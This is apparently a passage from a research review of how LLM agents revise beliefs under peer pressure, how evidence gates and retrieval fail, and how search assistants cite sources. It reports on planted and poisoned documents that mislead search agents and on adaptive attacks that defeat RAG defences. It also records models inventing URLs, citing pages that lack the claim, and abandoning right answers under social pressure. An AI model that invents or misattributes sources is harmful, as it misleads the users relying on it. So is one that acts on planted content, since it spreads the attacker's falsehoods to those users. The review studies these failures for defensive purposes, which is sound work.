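| Method | Each label errs independently | One error reverses all five labels |
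|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| All records, no gate | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| All records plus neighbours' beliefs | 81.7% | 83.9% |
| Gate, one record needed | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Gate, three agreeing records needed | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Gate, five agreeing records needed | 51.1% | 84.0% |

Requiring three agreeing records gave the same accuracy as having no gate because the majority among five records always contains at least three. The requirement only slowed the agents, which took an average of 2.3 rounds to reach the right answer, compared with 1.6 without the gate. Agents that never reached it were counted as taking eight rounds. Agents with the gate did better than those that also pooled their neighbours' beliefs, but so did agents that used the records alone. The experiment tested only one pooling rule, which was not tuned.

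Requiring five matching labels made the gate very reliable when it admitted evidence. If errors are independent, all five labels are right 33% of the time and all wrong only 0.03% of the time. But in the remaining two-thirds of cases, the agents kept their starting answers, which were mostly wrong. If 90% of the agents had started with the right answer, accuracy under the same rule would have been about 93%.

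When the five labels share one error, they always agree, so even the strictest threshold admits a set of wrong labels. Drawing the records from five different issuers did not prevent this. The agents were also far too confident, because they multiplied the factors for all five labels when the labels together justified only a single factor of 4.

At an error rate of 50%, the labels carry no information. Agents behind the three-record gate were still right more often than agents that did not interact, because a coin toss is right half the time and the agents started at 26% accuracy. But they assigned worse probabilities. The Brier score here is the average squared gap between 100% and the probability assigned to the right answer, so lower is better. It was 0.44 with independent errors and 0.46 with shared errors, compared with 0.38 for no interaction.

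### Quiz questions with no evidence

The second test used KAIROS, a set of 3,000 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creative problem-solving. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) first record a model's own answer and then construct peers whose answers depend on it. If the model was right, each peer repeats its answer or gives a wrong one. If the model was wrong, each peer repeats the mistake, gives a different wrong answer or gives the right one. The model also sees an invented history of how often the peers agreed with it in earlier rounds.

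The peers offer no sources, so a gate has nothing to admit. Alqithami applied one to recorded answers from GPT-4o:

| Condition | Accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 72.4% | – | – | – |
| After seeing peers | 67.8% | 411 | 273 | 154 |
| After seeing peers and reflecting | 69.8% | 327 | 249 | 121 |
| Gate applied to the reflected answers | 72.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

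The gate blocked all 697 changes that remained after reflection. Without a record, it always returns the first answer, so its accuracy equals the starting accuracy. A program that never read the peers' messages would get the same score. The 2.6-point gain over the reflected answers therefore shows that these peers did more harm than good, but it doesn't measure the gate's ability to judge them.

The same applies to his simulation of 20 fully connected agents with no evidence. When they pooled and then sharpened their beliefs, every agent ended up at least 90% sure of the wrong answer in 48.8% of 500 trials. This never happened with the gate, but the gated agents kept their starting answers, about half of which were wrong.

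Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give a break-even rule for whether to allow such changes. If a share a of the first answers is right, revision raises accuracy only when

(share of wrong answers corrected) / (share of right answers abandoned) > a / (1 − a)

For GPT-4o on KAIROS, the right-hand side is 0.724/0.276, or 2.6. After reflection, the model corrected 30% of its wrong answers and abandoned 15% of its right ones. This ratio of 2 is below 2.6, so blocking the changes raised accuracy.

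### Blocking only the harmful changes

A better gate would block only the harmful changes. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) explains that this is hard without outside evidence because a change can be harmful only if the first answer was right. A program that picked out the harmful changes would therefore have to distinguish right first answers from wrong ones.

Hu measured how well open models' stated confidence, answer probabilities, and internal activations indicate whether their first answer is right. Given one right and one wrong first answer, the best signals ranked them correctly 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. A gate tuned to catch about 95% of harmful answer changes also blocked most of the beneficial ones. The models' explanations for changing their answers did not help, since a classifier trained on one model's explanations did no better than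 chance.

An outside record can get past this limit because it adds information the model did not have. Having the model state in advance what would justify changing its answer might also help, but the evidence is thin. When one small model did this, a judge found that about 37% of its 76 harmful changes violated the conditions it had stated. However, the model still changed its answer about as often as before, and the judge came from the same model family. The 37% figure also does not show whether the judge would have flagged beneficial changes less often.

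### Scientific claims with retrieved passages

The third test included evidence that the gate could admit. Alqithami used 200 claims from SciFact, a dataset of about 1,400 expert-written scientific claims that Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fact or Fiction*. The correct label was "supported" for 82 of the claims, "contradicted" for 41 and "not enough information" for 77, so always answering "supported" would score 41%.

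A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, first judged each claim from memory. A program then searched 5,183 abstracts and returned up to 16 sentences, two from each of eight abstracts. To create majority pressure, the same model wrote three messages disagreeing with its first answer. It was instructed to offer no evidence, but some messages cited unnamed studies, so the pressure was not purely social.

An entailment model compared every passage with the claim. It used the highest support score or the highest contradiction score, whichever was larger, and gave no label if that score was below 0.90. The full gate then looked at the answer that Qwen gave after reading both the passages and the peers' messages. It accepted this answer only if it passed three tests:

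- The entailment model's label matched the answer.
- The record behind the label was unaltered, recent and about the same claim.
- The answer cited the document in that record.

Otherwise the gate kept the answer from memory. The last two columns count changes from that answer:

| Method | Accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 49.0% | – | – |
| Majority pressure, no passages | 23.5% | 89 | 38 |
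| Passages, no pressure | 61.5% | 20 | 45 |
| Passages and majority pressure | 33.5% | 70 | 39 |
| Same, but pressure also shaped the search | 32.5% | 75 | 42 |
| Accept any answer that cites a retrieved document | 33.5% | 69 | 38 |
| Entailment model alone | 50.0% | 26 | 28 |
| Full gate | 53.0% | 12 | 20 |
| Full gate, pressure also shaped the search | 52.0% | 12 | 18 |

The citation rule accepted 196 of the 200 answers, including 132 wrong ones, and scored the same as having no gate. The model nearly always cited something, so the presence of a citation did not separate good answers from bad ones. Even when the model had received no passages, it listed citations for 120 of the claims.

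The full gate accepted 51 answers, of which 20 were wrong. Fifteen were the same as the answer from memory. Of the 36 that differed, 20 corrected a mistake, 12 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 4 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Most of these errors came from the entailment model, which labeled 108 claims and was right about only 54. Alqithami tried 45 settings on separate training claims, but none met the target of being right at least 80% of the time. The search found at least one relevant document for 91% of the claims that had evidence, so it was not the main problem. One likely cause is that a single misleading sentence among 16 passages was enough to produce a label. The entailment model also could not return "not enough information" as a finding, so any label it gave to one of the 77 claims for which that was the correct answer was wrong. The gate could therefore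 keep a first answer of "not enough information" but could never correct another answer to it.

Requiring the entailment model and Qwen to agree raised the share of accepted answers that were right from 50% to 61%. Both models had read the same passages, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

The gain over answering from memory was 8 claims out of 200, or 4 percentage points, which is inconclusive (95% interval −1.5 to 9.5). Answers to 20 claims went from wrong to right, and answers to 12 went from right to wrong. If changes in either direction had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 21% of the time. A test would probably need at least twice as many claims to determine whether there is a real gain.

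The gate's advantage over pressured retrieval, 53.0% against 33.5%, came mostly from its fallback, which was to use the model's answer from memory. On the 149 claims where the gate accepted nothing, that answer was right 75 times. Alqithami also tested a version that accepted the same 51 answers but otherwise used the model's answer under majority pressure. It was right on only 28 of the 149 claims, and its overall accuracy was 29.5%.

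Qwen scored highest when it read the passages and never saw the peers' messages. If a designer can keep those messages from the model, for example by having it answer from the passages before any discussion, that may help more than a gate with a weak entailment model. In another comparison on SciFact, *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) also found that checking claims against outside evidence worked better than debate among models, although it measured faithfulness to the evidence rather than accuracy.

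### When social pressure shapes the search

In one condition, the model read the majority's messages before writing the search query. About five of the eight documents this query retrieved also appeared in the ordinary search results. The new results included a relevant document for 91.9% of the claims that had evidence, slightly more often than the ordinary results did. The gate's accuracy fell by one point, and 21 of the 48 answers it accepted were wrong.

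This is weak evidence that steering a search is harmless. The ordinary search used the claim's own words, while the steered one used a query written by the model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pressure. The collection also contained only research abstracts, whereas a slanted query on the open web can reach pages whose authors want to mislead.

### Altered, old and misplaced records

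The gate's mechanical checks rejected every record that Alqithami had altered, made too old or tied to a different claim, and accepted all the intact originals.

The test did not assess whether the labels were correct. Half of them were wrong, and the gate accepted intact records whether their labels were right or wrong. The test also used a fixed clock and records created for it, so the perfect score does not predict how the gate would perform against a real attacker.

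### Gates written into the prompt

A designer can also tell the model to change its answer only for good evidence. Tang and Lin tested such an instruction on questions from medicine, law and science, including some from SciFact. A model read an excerpt and answered yes or no. The researchers then told it that another assistant, specialised in the field, had given the opposite answer. In the main experiment, which covered 1,989 questions and did not include the instruction, the opposing answer lowered the accuracy of all five models by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

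The instruction told the model to revise only if the excerpt itself supported the change. With it, changes from right to wrong across three models fell from 171 to 76, while changes from wrong to right rose from 39 to 45. Unlike the KAIROS gate, the instruction was selective, probably because the model could reread the evidence. The models still lost 31 more right answers than they gained, so refusing every change would have done better. The prompts with and without the instruction also contained different amounts of filler text, which may have affected the result.

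The instruction helped less when the other assistant gave a two-sentence argument. Claude Sonnet 4 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 20.2% of cases with the instruction and 24.7% without it, and none of the other six models showed a clear reduction. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, followed wrong arguments only 5% to 10% of the time without the instruction, so it had fewer errors to prevent.

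This kind of gate is weaker than Alqithami's because the model itself decides whether the condition holds. If a persuasive argument makes the model misread the excerpt, it will also conclude that the excerpt supports the change.

### The checker and the timing of the check

Using a separate program helps only if its checker is good. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes the Active Provenance Gate, which compares each sentence in a summary of a debate with the debate's records. The gate publishes the summary only if the records support at least 95% of its sentences. If repeated repairs fail, it publishes a list of the unresolved disagreements instead. When one small model both wrote and checked the summaries, it wrongly passed unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. A stronger checker rejected 63.3% of the outputs that hid irreconcilable disagreements.

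In 90 simulated crisis meetings, repairs raised the average share of supported sentences from 29% to 62% under severe conflict and from 18% to 59% under mild conflict. The gate still blocked 75% of the summaries under severe conflict and 60% under mild conflict. A model also supplied these scores, and no person checked them, so some of the blocked summaries may have been sound. In a survey of 33 people, participants trusted a report of disagreement more than an invented compromise in a deadlocked case, which suggests that a refusal can be useful to readers.

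*Minority Sentinel* (2026) shows how much potential accuracy a cautious gate can miss when it has no evidence records. It trains a classifier on patterns in debate logs to decide when to overrule a two-to-one majority. A perfect classifier would have raised accuracy by 10 points, because the minority was often right. The trained classifier overruled only 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. When a language model judged the debates instead, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

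An external check can also come too late to change the outcome. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), the judges were unanimous on only 25% of the candidate answers before they debated. After one round, they agreed so widely that replacing any one judge's vote with the result of an external check did not change the majority in any of the 2,037 cases. A contract avoids this problem by letting a record change each agent's belief directly, instead of counting it as a single vote.

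The simplest gates only check that the agent looked at something. One in *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) blocks a final answer if the agent has not opened any source. Stricter versions also tested whether the text covered the question or whether the answer had the right format, and they intervened more often but less accurately.

Gates on what agents store in memory also depend on the checker. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), testing each proposed lesson before storing it helped most on tasks where a program could check the result against the state of a tool or database. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that Bayesian updating did no better than overwriting old memories on a benchmark with few contradictions. Bayesian updating had a large advantage on a benchmark with contradictory and outdated information once the researchers supplied an estimate of how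 reliable each observation was.

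## How retrieval misses, slants or admits planted evidence

A gate or a language model can assess only the passages it receives. Suppose there is a false rumour that the mayor resigned on Monday, and the council's website has a short notice that she remains in post. An agent checking the rumour may miss the notice because its query is worded as if she resigned, the index doesn't include the council's site, the ranker favours pages that repeat the word "resignation", or the notice ranks sixth and the model reads only five passages. Even if the notice is retrieved, three reprints of one mistaken story may outweigh it. Hash and signature checks don't detect these failures, because every record is genuine.

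### Questions that presume the answer

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured what happens when a wrong guess gets into the question. They built 200 small collections of fictional documents, some supporting the right answer and some a wrong one. In some runs the user suggested the wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. The table shows how far three rates fell, in percentage points, compared with runs without a guess:

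| Model | Right answers | Search returned counter-evidence | Agent opened counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models often failed to find the counter-evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but often did not open it, and the last three models mostly opened it and still gave more wrong answers. Three larger Claude models showed no detectable loss. The search tool matched keywords, and GPT-5.6 Luna tended to repeat the guessed name in its queries, which favoured pages containing that name. Searching by meaning might do less damage.

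An agent's own earlier work can have a similar effect. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten searches along a dead end, or an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Qwen3-Next moved to a productive line of search in 23.5% of runs after the dead end and 87% after the irrelevant searches. Seven other models showed gaps of 4 to 17 percentage points, and one showed none.

### What the index and the ranker leave out

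Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A search index built by following these requests may therefore contain a rumour but not the newspaper's correction. The figures do not show how much any one index is missing, since a site can bar one company's crawler and admit another's.

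If the right page is in the index, the ranker still has to put it near the top. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, a study for the FEVER workshop on fact verification, compared six language-model rankers with BM25, a standard formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each ranker put a correct passage first:

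| Ranker | NQ (Wikipedia) | LitQA2 (scientific papers) | DRUID (web evidence for fact-checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 46 | 67 | 66 |
| Jina turbo | 56 | 61 | 69 |
| Jina base | 68 | 65 | 65 |
| Cohere | 65 | 76 | 68 |
| BGE | 68 | 78 | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 51 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 50 | 73 |

The language models beat word matching by a wide margin on Wikipedia but by at most 7 points on web evidence, which is the closest of the three sources to an agent's normal work. Limits on input length probably explain GPT-4o's low score on scientific papers.

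To find out why the rankers made mistakes, the researchers subtracted the BM25 score of the best wrong passage from that of the best correct one. The rankers made many more mistakes when the difference was low, meaning that a wrong passage shared more words with the query. For example, a page headed "Mayor's resignation: what we know about the resignation" shares more words with a query about the mayor's resignation than a notice that she remains in post. On DRUID, all six rankers agreed with BM25's preferences more often than with the correct labels.

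A prompt written for fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score on DRUID from 73% to 83%, so better instructions can recover some of the loss. These rankers are now old, but *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) still finds that shared wording can distort measures of how similar texts are in meaning.

Search by meaning also has trouble telling a claim from its denial. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit documents so that each contradicted one claim in the original, producing about 63,000 pairs. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, the keyword-based method BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two meaning-based retrievers did so in only 58% and 56%, close to chance. If a report of the resignation and a denial get nearly the same score, small differences in wording can decide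 which one the search returns.

With the edited documents added, the top 20 results also covered a 21% to 24% smaller share of the relevant claims. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because there were almost twice as many claims for the same 20 places.

The order of search results also affects which answer agents adopt. Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the document with the wrong answer first increased adoption of that answer by 8 to 66 points in the nine models with a clear effect. When they put all the evidence in the prompt instead, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models. The searching agents could make only three tool calls, which may have made the first result more important than usual.

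### Pages that the agent finds but does not open

Search results usually show a short extract from each page, and an agent may answer from the extracts alone. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on facts that had changed after their training. When GPT-5.6 Luna used its own web search, it opened no page in 53.6% of cases. Five months after Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as CEO of PayPal, the model was asked whether Chriss held the job. It searched PayPal's site for his name, received 18 results, opened none and wrongly answered yes.

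In a controlled test of seven model configurations, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Harder questions could explain part of that gap, but another test suggests that reading the page helps. Given 50 claims about sport, one Gemma model endorsed 14 outdated ones when it had to find the page itself, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. It endorsed none when the researchers put the page in the prompt.

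### True documents that give a one-sided picture

An agent can also reach a slanted conclusion from documents that are all accurate. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, asked 210 questions on controversial issues and added accurate documents that argued for only one side. A separate model labelled each answer as for, against or neutral.

When the added documents made up about 19% of the arguments on a topic, answers on the side they favoured led by 37 percentage points when the documents argued one way and 33 when they argued the other. Even at a share of 6.4%, the lead was 12 or 13 points. The model read only the top five results, so the added documents may have made up much more than 19% of what it read.

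An accurate document can also mislead if it answers a slightly different question, as when an article reports the resignation of the next town's mayor. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, added factual documents of this kind to search collections. Across 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3.

### Copies that look like confirmation

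*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection. Most of the copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndicated content.

The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people. The table gives the percentage of false claims each model accepted:

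| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | Three reports, with a note that all are reprints of one story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6 | 71 | 74 |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21 | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 |

The two small models treated reprints as confirmation, even with the note against doing so. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it seems to respond to the number of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It accepted a single report 64% of the time, and three reprints should count as one report, but with the note it rejected every reprinted claim, including true ones.

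Sources that share only part of their information fall between copies and independent reports. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives the number of independent reports that k related ones are worth:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, three estimates of a crowd's size are as informative as 1.5 independent ones, ten are as informative as about 1.8, and adding more never raises the figure above 2.

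### Planted documents

All of these failures can happen by accident, but people can also publish pages to mislead agents. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an invented article on his own website about technology journalists who excel at eating hot dogs, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated his claims within 24 hours, while Claude did not, according to Futurism. Presumably few other pages covered the subject, so a search would have found little to contradict him. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) lists the episode as an AI incident.

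*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that web pages planted with false information need a different defence from the one most developers have worked on. That defence is aimed at indirect prompt injection, in which a web page contains a hidden command, such as an order to send money. An attack by content instead gives the agent false or misleading information, such as a ticket seller's promise of a 90% refund that it will never pay. A filter that looks for instructions will miss this attack because it contains none, and a false offer can be worded exactly like a true one. The agent therefore has to check the claim against other evidence and find out who is making it.

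He tested 19 models on 60 invented cases, each asking the model to decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary for its user. Each model passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents, and together they passed on nearly all of the fraudulent charity appeals. When he added a sentence refuting the document, the range fell to 3.3–76.7%. When he also added a critical note about the source, it fell to 0–31.7%.

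These results support checking facts, but they are better than an agent could achieve today. Schlichtkrull supplied a correct refutation every time, but he puts the accuracy of the best automated fact-checkers at 60% to 65% on real claims. Like *DRNoise*, his test also included no documents that a model should have accepted. Planted evidence can mislead the fact-checkers too. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) planted false evidence for two automated systems to find, and its success rate was 8.9% to 21.2% higher than that of the strongest earlier attack.

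A few planted pages can be enough to mislead a search agent. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) placed invented pages promoting a product among real search results and counted how often an agent recommended that product. Across 13 models, the rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. One planted page misled Gemini 3 Flash 39% of the time, two apparently separate sources 55%, and three 77%. Repeating a single source made little difference. The experiment began with the pages already in the search results, and getting them there is often the hard part.

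A model that resists planted pages can also wrongly reject genuine products. In a small side test with no planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed a genuine software product in 8 of 10 cases.

### What the defences achieve and what they cost

Some defences filter documents before the model reads them. This can remove crude forgeries, but *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) concedes that no filter at this stage can stop a false document that is relevant to the question. If the question is where Mount Everest is, a page that places it in Spain is as relevant as one that places it between Nepal and Tibet. *GuardRAG* (2026) instead looks for groups of documents that appear coordinated. It works poorly when the search returns only a few planted documents, and it may discard honest sources because they agree.

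**Answering from each document separately.** The model answers once per passage, and a program takes the majority answer, so one persuasive passage cannot affect how the model reads the others. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), this reduced successful manipulation from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. Adding two defences at the search stage lowered these rates to 25.6% and 21.3%, but took six times as long with five passages and eleven times as long with ten. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines numerical representations of the passages instead of votes. In one test with a fifth of the passages false, its accuracy was 68% and 1% of attacks succeeded. Methods that answer from single passages do badly when the answer requires several documents, as in the supplier tasks of *DRNoise*.

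**Counting independent origins.** Metales and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a claim once two apparently separate groups of reports support it. The rule blocked half of the true claims, most of which had only one origin. It also accepted 57% of false claims with ten copies. Their program recognised each copy 92% of the time and treated any copy it missed as a new source. The chance of missing at least one of the ten was therefore 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

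Showing a model one report from each group and letting it judge worked better. In a test that inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims before this change. With one report per group, it accepted 9% of those spread by copying and 14% of those spread by rewording, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 points. For Llama 3.2, acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. When the rewritten copies included invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims.

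To recognise reworded copies, the program checks whether a later article contains new names, dates or figures. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports, but it caught 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source. Such articles often add details of their own. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that addresses the more useful question of where each source's support ultimately came from.

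Counting only one report per source can also discard useful evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol used only the first report from each source in all 744 cases where reports shared a source label but had independent errors. Three reporters at one newspaper who investigate separately should get more weight than a single reporter.

**Requiring a search for counter-evidence.** Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading answer before finishing. When the question included a wrong guess, this raised accuracy by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5. MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. A second search can also lead a system to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *CounterRefine* (2026), the system correctly dated a founding to 1920, then changed its answer to 1958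 after finding evidence about when the municipality was established.

A designer can also reserve places for both sides. Yang and colleagues used a small classifier to select two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, and told the model to weigh both sides. This cut the 37- and 33-point leads to about 2 points, while the instruction alone left leads of 26 and 29 points. The classifier added about 1.5% to answer-writing time on a graphics processor, or 16% on an ordinary processor. Equal places make sense for contested issues, but on a settled question they would give a false claim as much space as a true one.

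*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also aims to return supporting and refuting passages, but only from those already retrieved. If the search missed the council's notice, neither method can return it.

Restricting the agent to an approved list of sources would have excluded Germain's website with very little extra computation. But many reputable news sites bar AI crawlers, so the list may contain outlets that the agent cannot read. A list also doesn't prevent one-sided selection or an honest newspaper's mistakes, and Ge and colleagues found no gain from removing low-rated outlets. Approved lists are most useful for questions with an obvious authority, such as a council's own records.

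### When most of the retrieved documents are false

Majority voting fails once most passages give the same false answer, and *PRA-RAG* also relies on an honest majority. *RAGuard* (2026) reports that existing methods for making the answering model more robust perform worse when false passages dominate.

Some defences fail much earlier. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines a document filter, a ranking by trust and a vote among three language models. A known attack made an undefended system give the false answer 79% of the time, and the combination reduced this to 1%. After the attacker adapted to the filter, the defended system gave the false answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for an undefended system in the same test.

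On three document collections, the ranking and the vote worked until 21%, 25% and 56% of the retrieved passages were false. The researchers had expected the limit to be half. At a limit of 21%, only one passage in five can be false. The three models came from different companies but read the same passages. Their agreement reached 96% while the attack succeeded about 99% of the time.

Counting origins still protects against a hundred copies of one false story if the program recognises them as copies, but it doesn't protect against separate sources that coordinate a lie. In the simulation by Metales and colleagues, phi4 accepted 60% of such lies with or without origin counting. Reserving places for opposing documents can still work when most documents are false, provided the search returns some true ones.

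A new search or an approved source can bring in evidence from outside the first results. Ten websites that repeat the rumour would outnumber the council's notice, but an agent that always opens the council's own site would still read the notice.

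## Audits of citations in deployed search and research assistants

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose or wrote the documents. In an audit, they put questions to products that people and agents already use, and check the citations that come back. In a well-known early audit, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang (2023) had people judge answers from four generative search engines, which search the web and write a reply with citations. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, while 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. A sentence with no citation lowers the first figure but not the second. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes both figures as a warning against simply counting citations.

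Those products are now out of date. More recent audits cover newer systems and measure faults that the 2023 study did not, including citations to URLs that never existed and to real pages that are poor sources.

### Dead and invented addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether cited web addresses work. They tested ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Two of the ten were "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on ExpertQA, whose questions span 32 fields, and collected 168,021 addresses.

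A program requested each address. If the site returned an error or the connection failed, the program looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine. It classified a dead address with an archived copy as stale, because the page had once existed, and a dead address with no copy from any date as invented. It did not count refusals (code 403) as dead, since they usually mean that a site blocks automated visitors.

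Across the ten systems, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead and 3.0% to 13.3% were apparently invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent had the highest rate of both. OpenAI's deep research agent had rates of 10.1% and 3.5%, so most of its dead links had once led to real pages.

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. But Google's Gemini agent supplied almost three-quarters of the two agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than the average for the simpler systems. The higher combined rate therefore reflects Google's agent more than research agents in general.

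On ExpertQA, 8.2% of cited URLs were dead. The rate varied by field, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

The archive test treats a real page as invented if nobody archived it. In the Pew sample of real pages described earlier, it would have misclassified more than a third of the dead addresses as invented. The evidence of invention is stronger for four of OpenAI's search systems. They produced about 110 dead addresses between them, and none had an archived copy, which would be very unlikely if most had been real. An invented address can also be mistaken for a real one if the site returns a success code for it.

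Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program called urlhealth, which runs these checks, and let them correct their citations before finishing. On 435 ExpertQA questions, the share of dead addresses fell sharply:

| Model | Without urlhealth | With urlhealth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The true rates with urlhealth are probably somewhat higher. For GPT-5.1 and Claude, the program could not classify about a fifth of the addresses. In a browser check of 600 unclassified addresses, 89% worked or were only blocking bots. If the other 11% were dead, the rates for these two models would rise by about 2 percentage points. The paper also reports that 1.8% of the addresses in GPT-5.1's final answers were invented, which is inconsistent with the figure of 0.6% dead.

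The model also has to act on urlhealth's results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final addresses were still dead. A model that uses the tool well can still replace a dead link with any page that loads. The experiment did not measure whether the new page supported the claim.

### Working links to pages that lack the claim

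A working link is a poor guide to whether the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports by 14 models and found that the links usually worked and led to relevant pages. Of the paper's three measures, the models scored lowest on factual accuracy, and their accuracy fell as they searched more.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, use their title phrase for citations that point to real, accessible pages but still mislead. They took 11,200 question titles from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine and law to bicycle repair. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put every question to ten models with built-in search, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. GPT-4o mini then judged 761,495 citations for three kinds of failure:

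| Failure | Meaning | Example | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The page does not contain the claim | Grok 4.1 correctly described the layers of an image-recognition model but cited a tutorial without those details | 30.6% |
| Suitability | This kind of source is not credible enough for the subject | Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a fitness app's blog on exercise after giving blood | 27.1% |
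| Alignment | The page's purpose conflicts with what the user needs | Perplexity's Sonar cited a probiotics seller on whether probiotics protect swimmers | 5.1% |

The judge scored fidelity, from best to worst, as "supported", "amplified" (the answer drops an important qualification), "contradicted" (it reverses a claim or makes a cautious one unconditional), "misattributed" (the page is only loosely related) or "fabricated" (the page supports none of the claims). Only the last two count as failures, so a citation can pass even if a newspaper reports that the mayor may resign and the answer states that she will. The 30.6% excludes such answers, which may mislead a reader more than a correct fact with the wrong link.

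"Fabricated" is also a harsh label for some citations. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with COVID-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Seo and colleagues present this as a fabricated claim because the figure is not on the page. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives a survival rate of 99.4%. A gate that looks only for the number would reject this citation, but a person who checked the arithmetic would accept it.

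The fidelity failure rate was 12.9% for Anthropic's models and 43.8% for OpenAI's. Part of this gap may come from how the companies mark citations. Anthropic's and Google's systems return the text that each citation covers. For the other three companies, including OpenAI, the researchers had to assume that each citation covered two sentences around its marker.

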